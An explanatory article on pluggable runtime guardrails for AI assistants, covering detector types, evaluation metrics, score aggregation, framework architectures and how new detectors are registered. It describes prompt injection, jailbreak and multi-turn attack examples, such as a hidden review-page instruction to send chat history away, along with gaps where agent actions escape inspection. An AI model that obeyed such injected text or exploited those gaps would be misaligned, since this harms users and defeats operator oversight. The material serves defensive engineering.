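# Pluggable runtime guardrails for AI assistants: how sets of threat detectors are built, extended and given memory

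## What runtime guardrails are and what they look for

A runtime guardrail is software that sits between an AI assistant and the people, documents and tools it interacts with. It checks the text going in and out while the assistant is in use, and can block, alter or flag that text. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways round the refusals, so a guardrail gives the operator a second line of defence. Many guardrails consist of a core, which receives the text, and a set of detectors. Each detector looks for one kind of threat and returns a verdict for the core to act on.

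Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, put the idea as a condition. Let X be the text under inspection, either the user's prompt or the model's reply R. The guardrail maps X to *allow* or *block*, and on *block* the user gets a stock refusal instead of R. An attack with goal G succeeds only if

Assess(X) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Judge is the test of whether the reply serves the attacker's goal. The attacker has to get past the guardrail and the model's own training with the same attempt.

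A rule in a separate component can be released like any other software update, in hours or days, whereas retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and the developer then has to recheck everything else the model does. Speed matters because attackers have broken new defences within hours of their release, as *Rapid Response* (2024) notes. Many companies that run an assistant could not retrain its model anyway. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, one organisation often trains a model and others build applications on it, sometimes with no more than the right to send it queries. Training still has a role, and *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), part of a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), says that effective prevention of jailbreaks requires ongoing updates to it.

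### The attacks

An LLM receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any fetched web pages reach the model as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts have authority. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the shared channel by supplying text meant to make the assistant follow the attacker's instructions.

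In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of someone who tells a translation app to ignore its directions and return a silly phrase instead of a translation. In an indirect injection, the text sits in material that the assistant reads, such as a hotel's web page with a hidden line asking assistants to call the hotel the best in town. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish the two by whether the attacker can talk to the assistant or only controls something it may later retrieve. The person harmed by an indirect injection is often the user, who has done nothing wrong. A guardrail therefore has to check retrieved documents and tool results as well as user messages.

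A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a homework assistant not to give finished answers, a pupil might ask it to play a wizard who always gives them. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while IBM treats them as different techniques. The two are worth distinguishing because injection concerns whose instructions the assistant follows and jailbreaking concerns what the model will say, though a single message can attempt both.

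An assistant can leak data without being attacked, for example when a shop's assistant tells one customer another customer's delivery address. Attackers often try to extract the system prompt, which companies may regard as a trade secret. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which can look harmless on its own. The pupil might ask the homework assistant for an outline, then for one sentence at a time until the essay is finished. NIST describes one such published attack, Crescendo, which starts with prompts that seem benign and adapts to the model's replies. Its inventors first carried it out by hand, then automated it with a second LLM.

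These threats have been studied heavily, but it is hard to say how often they occur outside the laboratory. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's 2026 list for the third year running, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would leave it outside the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Kim and colleagues list an incident in which attackers used prompt injection to access private code repositories on GitHub. Sensitive information disclosure, OWASP's name for data leakage, came second in the practitioners' ranking, which closely matches the incident record.

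### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, which are lists of keywords or regular expressions (a notation for describing the shape of a string, such as an email address or a phone number). They take almost no compute to run, and anyone can read a rule to see why it fired, but they catch only what someone thought to write down. A rule can determine whether a reply contains something shaped like a phone number, but not whether a bedtime story is a disguised request for something the model should refuse. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives this limitation as the main reason to use a model as a judge, and divides threats into those that rules can decide and those that they cannot.

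The next type of detector is a small trained classifier. A developer labels examples of hostile and harmless text, then trains a compact model on them to score new text. Meta's Prompt Guard, a well-known example, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ensemble of small networks in *GuardNet* (2026) takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than LLMs on the same hardware. Classifiers can catch wordings that no rule lists, as long as those wordings resemble the training examples. They are known to be less accurate on unfamiliar text and against simple evasions.

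The third option is to have another language model judge the text. This judge may be a general-purpose LLM following written instructions or one fine-tuned (trained further) for the job, and it may write out its reasoning first. Judges handle disguise and context best, but they take the most time and money to run. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guardrails for AI systems that plan and carry out physical tasks in a simulator. Per task, a purely rule-based guardrail added 0.00 seconds, guardrails that make one call to a fine-tuned model for each check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that hand key steps to an LLM or run a debate between several added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The delay therefore varies more among LLM-based designs than between a single fine-tuned judge and a rule. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which also makes several calls per query, takes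 6.8 seconds and about 10,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill) to check an input, plus 3.6 seconds to check an output. Most of that delay is the round trip to an outside provider, so it would shrink if the operator ran the model in-house.

Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier, and GuardReasoner, a judge that reasons step by step, on the same sets of jailbreaks. GuardReasoner caught far more on some sets, but not on all of them. On 1,000 prompts that people had written and circulated online, Prompt Guard missed none and GuardReasoner missed 0.9%. On an attack that breaks a request into innocuous-looking pieces, Prompt Guard missed 94% and GuardReasoner 36%. On 315 jailbreaks in Bengali, Prompt Guard missed every one and GuardReasoner missed 35%. GuardReasoner used the most memory of any guardrail tested and had one of the longest delays.

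Judges are vulnerable because they too are language models reading hostile text. NIST warns that LLM-based detection systems are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. *GuardNet* argues that a classifier that can only output a score is less exposed to such attacks because it has no mechanism for carrying out an instruction hidden in its input.

### Measuring a detector

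Four numbers recur in tests of guardrails. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 18/900, or 2%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are attacks (90/108, or 83%), by the formula

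F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.87. In published work, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports recall of 95.5% and precision of 96.8% on jailbreaks of kinds absent from its training, for an F1 of 96.1%.

F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the same imaginary detector screened 100,000 messages containing the same 100 attacks, recall would stay at 90% and the false positive rate at 2%, but the detector would flag 1,998 harmless messages alongside 90 attacks. Precision would drop to about 4% and F1 to 0.08. Attacks are usually far rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test set, so a detector with a high published F1 may still flag mostly harmless messages in use. Ranking detectors by F1 scores from different papers also makes little sense, because the test data differ. The two LLM judges in *GuardNet* scored 0.828 and 0.807, ahead of the small classifiers,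 but on different data from *AdaptiveGuard*'s.

Similarly, the false positive rate depends on which harmless messages the testers chose. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one judge flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless requests that sound toxic, but no guardrail they tested flagged more than 8.3% of a set of everyday instructions.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim with the defence in place. It measures the guardrail and the model together, so it can be low even when the guardrail contributes nothing. Prompt Guard missed all of the Bengali jailbreaks, yet only 4.4% succeeded, the same as with no guardrail, because the model (Llama-3-8B) refused nearly all of them itself. Split-up requests succeeded 10% of the time without a guardrail and 8% with GuardReasoner, which missed 36% of them. If those misses had been independent of the model's own failures,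 the success rate should have fallen to about 4%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the gap could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the guardrail and the model tend to fail on the same inputs.

### From virus signatures to guardrail frameworks

The division of labour in a guardrail comes from older security software. Signature-based antivirus programs compare files with a list of patterns taken from known viruses, and intrusion detection systems do the same for network traffic. In both, the engine rarely changes but the list changes constantly, so customers get protection against new threats without installing a new program. The design has always missed threats that nobody has catalogued, because they match no signature. Rebuff, one of the first open-source prompt-injection filters of 2023, applied the idea to language models in four layers. Heuristics screened out suspicious input,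 and a dedicated LLM then judged what remained. A database held embeddings of past attacks, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, so that a reworded copy could still match. The last layer added a marker string, called a canary token, to the prompt. If the token appeared in the output, the prompt had leaked, and Rebuff stored the input responsible as a new signature. Its developers called it a prototype that could not give complete protection, and they listed user-defined detection strategies among the unfinished work.

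Research then grew quickly. Wang and colleagues catalogue two guardrails from 2022 and more than twenty from 2024. Ready-made toolkits also appeared, such as LLM Guard, which scans prompts and responses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared its own detectors with LLM Guard's injection scanner. By 2025 developers were publishing frameworks, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, that run several detectors behind one interface. Attention has since moved towards agents, which are assistants that act through tools as well as answer. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend OWASP's written guidance towards enforcement at runtime.

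### Where designers disagree

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no defence strategy that did well on scalability, resistance to attack, overhead and coverage at once. Stronger protection consistently required more time and tokens.

Some developers build many small detectors, each for a single threat, and add another when a new threat appears. Others train one guard model to cover many categories and retrain it as attacks change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version of this that saves compute by having light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to heavier ones. Its refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%. A third group thinks it is a mistake to judge each turn in isolation, and that detectors should be stateful, storing information from earlier turns to use in later verdicts.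 An operator could combine all three approaches, so the disagreement is mainly about which to work on first.

Much of the debate is about whether an additional detector catches attacks that the others miss, or mainly adds delay and false alarms. How quickly a guardrail can be repaired is also disputed. Mindgard, a security company, says that updating a guardrail by retraining can be expensive and slow, though it says so while presenting its own method, which needs no training. *AdaptiveGuard* reports reaching its best defence against a new wave of attacks after a median of two update steps, but each step is a round of training, and the figure leaves out the time needed to collect the examples, validate the result and deploy it. It is also unclear whether detectors that remember earlier parts of a conversation stop multi-turn attacks, and how many long, innocent conversations they would interrupt.

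## The case for many independent detectors behind one interface

Developers who build a guardrail from many detectors argue mainly that it is easier to maintain. A guardrail has to change often, and a change is safer when it touches one small component. If each detector does one job and returns its verdict in a common format, the operator can test it alone, adjust its threshold, replace it or switch it off without affecting the rest of the guardrail. A verdict can also identify the type of threat. If the log entry is "contains a customer's address", an engineer knows where to look, and the guardrail can mask the address and let the rest of the message through. If the verdict is only "unsafe", the guardrail can do little except refuse the whole message.

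In *OneShield*, DeLuca, Gentile and colleagues (2025) make this argument for the guardrail that IBM built for its internal model platform. They object that some existing guard models return only a yes or no, so a customer cannot set different thresholds for violence and profanity. They also object that protections built into a model may have blind spots, because the model is in effect checking itself.

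Testing OneShield's self-harm detector separately showed how much its precision depends on the data. On IBM's own test data, precision was 96%. IBM also ran the detector on submissions to InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers contribute training material for language models. Self-harm content is rare there, and precision fell to between 30% and 38%, even though the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.32% of the harmless text. Recall was 100%, but that figure deserves little weight because the percentages would fit only a handful of real cases (3 correct flags out of 8 gives 37.5% precision). An operator who knows about the false alarms can send self-harm flags to a person and let other detectors block automatically. A single combined score would make it harder to tell which category was producing them.

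Separate detectors can also differ in how much computation they need. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's framework of the same name, which has three main detectors, called scanners. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that detects explicit jailbreak phrasing in user messages and fetched content. AlignmentCheck, which Meta still calls experimental, uses a larger language model to check an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent is no longer doing what the user asked. CodeShield checks the code an agent writes against rules for insecure patterns in eight programming languages. Meta narrowed the second version of PromptGuard to explicit jailbreak techniques, which are repetitive and fairly easy to recognise. This narrower scope is easier to justify when AlignmentCheck is also running to detect subtler attacks.

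Chennabasappa and colleagues use a hypothetical travel assistant to show how the detectors divide the work. The assistant reads a review page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. PromptGuard scans the page on arrival, and if it flags the instruction, LlamaFirewall drops the page. If PromptGuard misses the instruction, the assistant may start summarising the chat history. Summarising it is unrelated to planning a holiday, so AlignmentCheck should flag the change and LlamaFirewall should halt the assistant before it sends anything.

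Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail at Oracle for AI agents working alone or together, and their tests in *MAS-Guard* provide evidence that separate checks catch different attacks. They switched parts of the guardrail off in turn and ran six sets of attacks on agents using the model GPT-5.6-Terra. Without a guardrail, 27.1% of attacks succeeded on average. Detectors inside each agent cut this to 7.8%, and adding a check of messages against a written description of each agent's role cut it to 5.1%. But on attacks that spread from one agent to another, the detectors inside the agents hardly helped (24.0% to 23.8%), while adding the role check halved the rate to 12.0%. In one case, a request to write a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records, which the detectors inside the agent let through and the role check blocked.

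Fixed rules about which agents may contact each other, and in what format, helped little on their own, reducing the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. An AI model wrote the role descriptions with access to each benchmark's documentation and, for the public benchmarks, sample tasks, so the gains may be smaller on traffic that nobody has sampled.

### From a message to a set of verdicts

The pipeline starts when text reaches a hook point, such as a user's message or the result of a tool. The text must first be normalised, or put into a standard form, so that detectors don't have to handle every way of writing the same thing. This includes decoding message formats, which DefenseClaw, Cisco's open-source guardrail for coding agents, does for six model providers. It also includes cleaning out stray spaces and invisible characters, which can stop a pattern rule from matching a word. Some designs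 leave cleaning to the detectors. LlamaFirewall has a separate scanner for hidden characters, and PromptGuard 2 splits text in a way that resists inserted spaces. Cleaning the text once in the core avoids repeated work, but a mistake there affects every detector.

According to Cisco's *Architecture*, DefenseClaw looks for a fingerprint of the text in a store of earlier verdicts before it runs any detector. If it finds a match, it reuses the stored verdict. This saves time on repeated content, but it is only safe when the verdict depends on the text alone. A detector that considers the rest of the conversation might need to judge the same text differently the second time.

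The core then chooses which detectors to run. In LlamaFirewall the developer lists the scanners to use for each message role, and Meta defines five roles: user, system, tool, assistant and memory. A developer might assign PromptGuard to user messages and AlignmentCheck to the assistant's. MAS-Guard chooses by a condition instead. Its detectors are called experts, and for each event *t* it selects the set

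Eₜ = {gₖ : eligibleₖ(τₜ, cₜ, Π) = 1},

where gₖ is the *k*-th expert, τₜ is the type of event, cₜ is the context that the guardrail can observe and Π is the operator's policy. Each expert comes with its own eligibility test, which returns 1 if the expert applies. Kachuee and colleagues wrote three experts, for injections typed by the user, for injections in tool results, and for tool calls that change something without support from the user's request. If an agent looks up a customer record, the result goes to the expert on tool results. If the agent then tries to email the record to someone, the expert on tool calls checks whether the user wanted that.

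The eligibility test saves model calls by skipping irrelevant events and any source the operator trusts. But an attacker who gains control of a trusted source may then bypass every expert.

Detectors can run in parallel or in sequence. OneShield runs all of its detectors at once, so the delay is that of the slowest, max(t₁, …, tₙ), rather than the sum. DeLuca and colleagues report that the slowest takes 0.521 milliseconds for prompts of up to 150 tokens. This is hard to believe, because one of the supposedly faster detectors is a model with 125 million parameters. Chennabasappa and colleagues timed a 22-million-parameter classifier at 19.3 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, though on longer text. DeLuca and colleagues may have meant seconds. A parallel design also uses computing power on every detector for every message, even when one simple rule would have been enough.

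Detectors that run in sequence can stop early. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* sets a fixed order: keyword filters, masking of personal information, the operator's own checks, and then LLM judges. This order also protects privacy, because the masking happens before the text goes to an outside model. If the detectors ran in parallel, they would all receive the unmasked message.

DefenseClaw can run pattern rules alone, rules followed by an LLM judge, or a judge alongside the rules. The second is the default, and Cisco says that it blocks serious rule matches at once and sends doubtful ones to the judge. Another default setting also lets the judge read messages on which the rules found nothing. Those are presumably most messages, so an operator who configures a judge and leaves that setting on may pay for a judge call on nearly every message.

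Finally, the core collects the verdicts in a form it can compare. A LlamaFirewall scan returns a decision (allow, block or ask a human), a reason and a score. In the examples in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a question about the weather in New York gets "allow" with a score of 0.0, while a blatant injection gets "block" with a score of 0.95 and PromptGuard's name as the reason. OneShield's detector of personal information returns a list of pairs, each containing a piece of the text and one of 13 types, which lets the guardrail mask only those pieces.

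### From verdicts to a decision

The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the detectors. Suppose two detectors score the same message 0.45 and 0.64, and the operator blocks anything at or above 0.7.

| Aggregation rule | Combined score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.545 | passes |
| Maximum | 0.64 | passes |
| 1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.64) | 0.80 | blocked |

Taking the maximum is simple and easy to explain, but several moderate suspicions never add up to a strong one. With the formula in the last row, they can. If the probabilities that a message contains each of two threats are 0.45 and 0.64, the probabilities that each is absent are 0.55 and 0.36. Multiplying these gives a 0.198 probability that both are absent, so the probability that at least one is present is about 0.80.

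This multiplication is valid only if the scores are genuine probabilities and the two threats occur independently, given the text. Often neither condition holds. If every message containing the less likely threat also contained the other, the correct answer would be 0.64, the same as the maximum. With no assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Using separate components does not guarantee independence. For example, all three MAS-Guard experts are prompts to the same model, Gemma-4-26B, so text that misleads one may well mislead the others.

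The formula also answers the wrong question when both detectors look for the same threat. Assume again that the scores are accurate probabilities, and that the detectors err independently on attacks and on harmless messages. Bayes' rule then gives

combined odds = (0.45/0.55) × (0.64/0.36) / prior odds ≈ 1.45 / prior odds,

where the prior odds are the odds of an attack before either detector has run. If half of all messages are attacks, the prior odds are 1 and the combined probability is 0.59. This is lower than 0.64, because a score of 0.45 is then mild evidence that the message is harmless. If one message in a hundred is an attack, the prior odds are 1/99 and the combined probability exceeds 0.99. The same two scores can therefore justify letting the message pass or blocking it, depending on how common attacks are.

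The "at least one" formula also causes a problem as the set of detectors grows, because a new detector can raise the combined score but never lower it. If ten detectors each return 0.12, meaning the message is probably harmless, the combined score is 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 0.72, which is enough to block it. The operator would have to reset the threshold whenever a detector was added, even though the design is supposed to let one component change without affecting the rest.

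Weighted sums have the opposite fault. Infrarix's *Prompt Firewall*, the documentation of a small project, gives the formula

risk = 0.4 × injection + 0.3 × harmful content + 0.2 × personal information + 0.1 × abnormality,

and blocks at 0.8. With these weights, a message that scores 1 for injection and 0 for everything else totals 0.4. That is below even the 0.5 at which the product starts removing suspect text, so by the formula an obvious injection would pass unchanged. The operator can alter the weights, but any weighted average lets clean results on irrelevant checks dilute an alarming result on the one that matters.

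MAS-Guard avoids arithmetic on scores. Each check returns only whether it found a violation and why, and the operator's policy attaches an action to each violation. An event can go ahead, go ahead with feedback that may lead the agent to correct itself (reflection), wait for the user's approval, or stop. If the checks disagree, the most restrictive action wins:

block > confirmation > reflection > allow.

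The result is predictable and needs no further model call. But one overly sensitive detector can block a message that all the others would allow, so false alarms add up across detectors.

An operator can also give some checks precedence. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a guardrail for small language models. Its input check first compares the request with a list of known harmless patterns and admits any match immediately. Otherwise, it rejects the request if either the pattern rules or Prompt Guard flags it. The list reduces needless refusals, but a hostile request that fit a harmless pattern would be admitted even if the other detectors would have flagged it.

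OneShield moves these choices into a separate component, the policy manager, which receives the findings of all the detectors and can apply rules that combine them. In an example from DeLuca and colleagues, a policy permits people's names and slightly edgy language, but blocks a sentence that combines a name with any detected hate. Neither detector could apply that rule alone. The separation also lets a company apply different privacy rules in Europe and California without changing the detectors.

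Still, some checks need more than the other detectors' findings. Zhou and colleagues tested an output check that compares the assistant's reply with documents retrieved before the reply was written. When they withheld those documents from the check but left the safeguards in place, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A design that gives every detector only the text would put such checks at the same disadvantage. OneShield's factuality detector avoids this by searching a reference collection itself, which duplicates work if the assistant has already retrieved the documents.

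Once the core reaches a decision, it acts on it and writes a log entry. When DefenseClaw blocks a request, it returns a normal-looking reply that announces the block, so the agent gets text it can read instead of a network error. DefenseClaw's policy engine attaches reasons to every decision, so Cisco can show operators how often each rule fired. SAFESHIELD logs the requests it allows as well as those it blocks, which lets operators search the allowed requests for missed attacks.

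### A library inside the application or a gateway outside it

Developers can run the whole pipeline inside the application. LlamaFirewall, for example, is a Python library that the application calls with a piece of text and its role. The application already holds the conversation, so it can pass as much context as a detector needs, and one function scans an entire exchange. But developers have to put the calls in the right places in every application that needs protection.

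Cisco's *What is DefenseClaw?* gives this duplication as the reason for putting the guardrail in a separate program. A small plugin in the coding agent redirects the agent's model calls to DefenseClaw's gateway, which normally runs on the same machine. The gateway inspects the prompt, forwards it to the model provider if the policy allows, inspects the reply and passes it back. Because the plugin makes no security decisions, one policy file and one audit log serve every agent on the machine, and the operator updates only one program when the policy changes.

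The gateway is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, redirected calls cannot go through until it restarts. However, if one of DefenseClaw's hooks inside the agent receives a malformed answer, the agent proceeds with the action by default. Cisco explains that a bad response should not take the agent down. That is reasonable for a tool people depend on at work, but it means that DefenseClaw does not block actions after every kind of fault.

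According to Cisco's *FAQ*, DefenseClaw's guardrail is off after installation. Once enabled, it starts in a mode that records verdicts without enforcing them, and Cisco recommends running it this way for 24 to 72 hours before turning on blocking. By default, only the pattern rules check the assistant's replies, even if the operator has set up an LLM judge for prompts. Cisco's *Overview* lists nine supported agents, which differ in whether DefenseClaw can block an action, ask the user about it or stop the agent when a check fails.

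### Which actions a guardrail checks

Detectors can examine only what reaches a hook point, however many of them the core runs. Cisco advertises that DefenseClaw inspects every prompt, completion and tool call a coding agent makes. Even if that is true, an agent may start a program that then writes files or opens network connections without another tool call.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure this gap. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight ways of arranging runtime controls. The arrangements range from no control to one in the operating system's kernel, which programs have to go through to open files or use the network. For each arrangement, they worked out which paths would cross a point where the control could evaluate the action. The table leaves out paths for which the answer depends on installation details.

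| Where the control sits | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over HTTP | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

Toyoda and colleagues class LlamaFirewall as a policy engine that runs inside the agent's process, based on its documentation rather than a test. Five of the 15 paths escape every arrangement outside the kernel. One is a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has finished. Neither combining a gateway with checks inside the agent nor adding detectors to the gateway blocks any of the five.

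They then tested the arrangements with real software. In each run, an agent performed the same 15 scripted actions, with no language model involved, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what actually happened. Comparing the control's log with the sensor's record showed whether the control had checked each action, missed it, or not needed to check it because something else, such as a network block, had prevented it.

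A gateway and permission checks together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions and denied one of them, but it missed the eighth and all seven tool calls. Combined, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. ActPlane's misses also show that the kernel's 13 paths are a maximum, which a product reaches only if it monitors the right operations.

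Moving everything into the kernel would leave text detectors such as PromptGuard with no text to inspect. A kernel control can record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call led to it or what the text said. For some paths, prohibition works better than inspection. When Toyoda and colleagues put the agent behind a network block, the block stopped both direct network connections that the gateway alone had missed.

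The 15 scripted actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis. The test measured whether a control evaluated an action, but a control can do that and still reach the wrong verdict. Toyoda and colleagues did not test DefenseClaw. Its gateway and hooks resemble the combination that missed eight actions, but it can also run the agent in a sandbox and limit where the agent sends traffic. These measures may close some of the paths that inspection leaves open.

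## How a new detector is added without changing the core

A core can run a detector that did not exist when its developers wrote it, as long as the detector keeps to a contract. The contract is a fixed description of what the core passes in and what the detector returns. In pseudocode, a small detector that stops an assistant from revealing a company's internal project names might look like this:

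```
detector ProjectNames:
    id      = "project-names"
    version = "1.0.0"
    runs_on = ["reply"]

    setup(config):
        names = config.names

    check(text, context):
        for name in names:
            if name appears in text:
                return verdict("block", score = 1.0,
                               reason = "internal project name")
        return verdict("allow", score = 0.0, reason = "")
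```

The core needs only a loop:

```
for detector in registry.at(hook_point):
    verdicts.add(detector.check(text, context))
```

Nothing in the loop refers to project names. If the operator adds another detector to the registry, the same loop will run it.

Many detectors need more input than a piece of text. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's model calls to different providers. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, it sends an outside detector the text, any images, the tools available to the model and the tool calls the model has made. The detector can also get the full set of messages, marked by role, when it checks a prompt. It doesn't get them when it checks a reply, so a detector that compares the answer with the question has to keep the question from the earlier call.

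Contracts also differ in how much a detector may do. A LiteLLM detector can block a request, let it pass or return altered text. Drupal, a system for building websites, gives its guardrail plugins four possible results: pass, stop, rewrite the input and rewrite the output. In DefenseClaw, a custom scanner can only observe and report, according to Cisco's guide *Add a custom scanner*. This limits the damage a faulty scanner can do, but it also means the scanner cannot itself mask a phone number, for example.

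The configuration lets two teams run the same code with different word lists or thresholds. After an incident, an engineer can use the version number to find out which version of a detector let a message through. CalypsoAI's *Working with scanner versions* describes a product in which operators can test a new version of a custom scanner before publishing it, and go back to an earlier version if the new one doesn't work properly.

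### Five ways to add a detector

Guardrails differ in how they add a finished detector to the registry. In the table below, a subclass is a class that inherits its basic structure from another, and a factory function takes a type name and creates an object of that type.

| Method | What someone has to edit | Who can do it | Restart needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass plus a line in the core's factory function | The guardrail's source code | A developer who can deploy a modified guardrail | Yes |
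| Function or object passed in at start-up | The application's start-up code | The application's developer | Yes |
| Automatic discovery | Nothing, once the module is in the right place | Anyone who can install files on the server | Usually |
| Rule file for a generic detector | The rule file | Anyone who can write a rule and edit the file | Only if the detector reads the file just once |
| Remote service | A registry entry with the service's address | The service's developer, with an administrator | Not if the core accepts registrations while running |

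LlamaFirewall creates scanners through a factory function, create_scanner, which is part of the core. Meta's *Adding a Custom Scanner* tells developers to write a subclass of BaseScanner and then add a branch to this function. The branch refers to a new entry in the list of scanner types, so developers presumably have to extend that list too. The guide calls the system modular, but if "pluggable" means that nobody has to touch the core, LlamaFirewall is not pluggable for new types of scanner. This probably still holds for anyone who installs the package, because in April 2026 PyPI still listed version 1.0.3, from 29 May 2025, as the latest release.

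Meta's example also needs repair before it will run. The sample scanner requires a configuration when the core creates it, but the sample branch supplies none, so Python raises an error. The scanner also returns a bare true or false instead of LlamaFirewall's usual result. Smaller changes are easier, and according to Chennabasappa and colleagues, any developer who can write a regular expression or an LLM prompt can update LlamaFirewall's customisable scanners.

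Protect AI's *Adding a new scanner* gives similar instructions for LLM Guard, the toolkit that scans prompts and responses. The developer puts a class inside the package and adds its name to a list there. The guide is for contributors to the project, but an application passes LLM Guard a list of scanner objects for each scan, so a developer could probably include a private scanner without changing the package.

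Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents, accepts new detectors when it starts. Its *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack* describes ten detectors matched to OWASP's list of risks for agents. Each detector is a function that takes a dictionary of context and returns a finding with a severity of info, warning or critical. A developer adds another by creating the guardrail with the ten defaults plus the new function.

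The PyPI page for *prompt-shield*, an open-source filter with 33 input detectors, describes a similar method. The developer writes a class with an ID, a severity and a version number, then passes it to the engine with one call to `register_detector`. The core doesn't change, but the application's code does, so someone has to deploy the new version.

LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* lets a developer add a detector by writing a class with one required method, apply_guardrail, and naming the class in a configuration file that the gateway reads when it starts. When LiteLLM streams a reply piece by piece, apply_guardrail receives the text only after the user has seen all of it, so the custom detector can log a problem but not prevent it. For built-in detectors that use the same method, LiteLLM by default holds the stream back until the check has finished. To block streamed text with a custom detector,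 the developer has to write a separate hook that handles the pieces as they arrive.

Automatic discovery removes the registration step. The prompt-shield registry, for example, finds the project's new detectors automatically. This is risky because anyone who can put a file in the right directory can change what the guardrail does. An operator may also believe a detector is running when it is not, a mistake that Cisco's documentation for DefenseClaw could easily cause.

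Cisco's *Add a custom scanner* describes a scanner as a separate program that reads a message and writes its verdict in JSON. To add one, the operator places it in a scanners directory with a short descriptor file and reloads the gateway's policy, with no restart. But according to Cisco's *Custom scanners*, discovery only checks that a descriptor exists and does not load the scanner, so a developer has to register it in Go code inside the DefenseClaw process. *Custom scanners* is more believable because it cites particular source files. The test suggested in *Add a custom scanner* sends a sample message straight to the scanner, so the scanner would pass even if DefenseClaw never called it. A better test is to send the sample through the gateway and look for the scanner's name in the log.

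Rule files let people who do not write software add detection rules. One of prompt-shield's detectors, numbered d030, applies rules that the operator writes in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. A security analyst who notices a new attack phrase could add a rule for it without editing any Python code. But such a detector can apply only the kinds of rule that its developer foresaw. For instance, it may be able to match a phrase but not to compare a reply with the documents the assistant retrieved.

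Running a detector as a remote service lets its developer use any programming language and release updates independently. LiteLLM introduced its generic interface because security companies otherwise had to propose a change to LiteLLM's code, including an entry in the source file that lists supported guardrails, then wait for a review and maintain the change. With the generic interface, a company runs a web service that accepts LiteLLM's standard request, and the operator adds the service's address to the configuration.

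LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* adds an approval step for detectors that use this interface. A developer submits the detector through the gateway, which marks it as pending. An administrator then approves or rejects it. After approval, the gateway loads the detector into memory and can start using it.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail makes it easier to switch between existing detectors. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, a developer creates a detector by name, passes it some text and reads the result. To try another detector, the developer changes the name and any settings the new one requires. 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* describes a detector that runs either on the operator's own machine or on 0DIN's servers, depending on one argument. *AnyGuardrail*, part of the library's reference documentation, shows that the names come from a list the library defines, so adding a detector that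 isn't on the list probably means changing the library.

### When a detector crashes or times out

When a detector crashes, takes too long or returns something the core cannot read, the core has to either let the message through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). If it fails open, anyone who finds a text that crashes the detector can get past it, and if it fails closed, one broken detector can stop the assistant for everybody.

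A guardrail that fails closed blocks a message whenever a detector fails, so adding detectors makes these blocks more frequent. Suppose a guardrail sends every message to ten remote detectors, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and that their failures are independent. All ten will work for 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0% of messages, so the guardrail will block about one message in a hundred because a detector failed.

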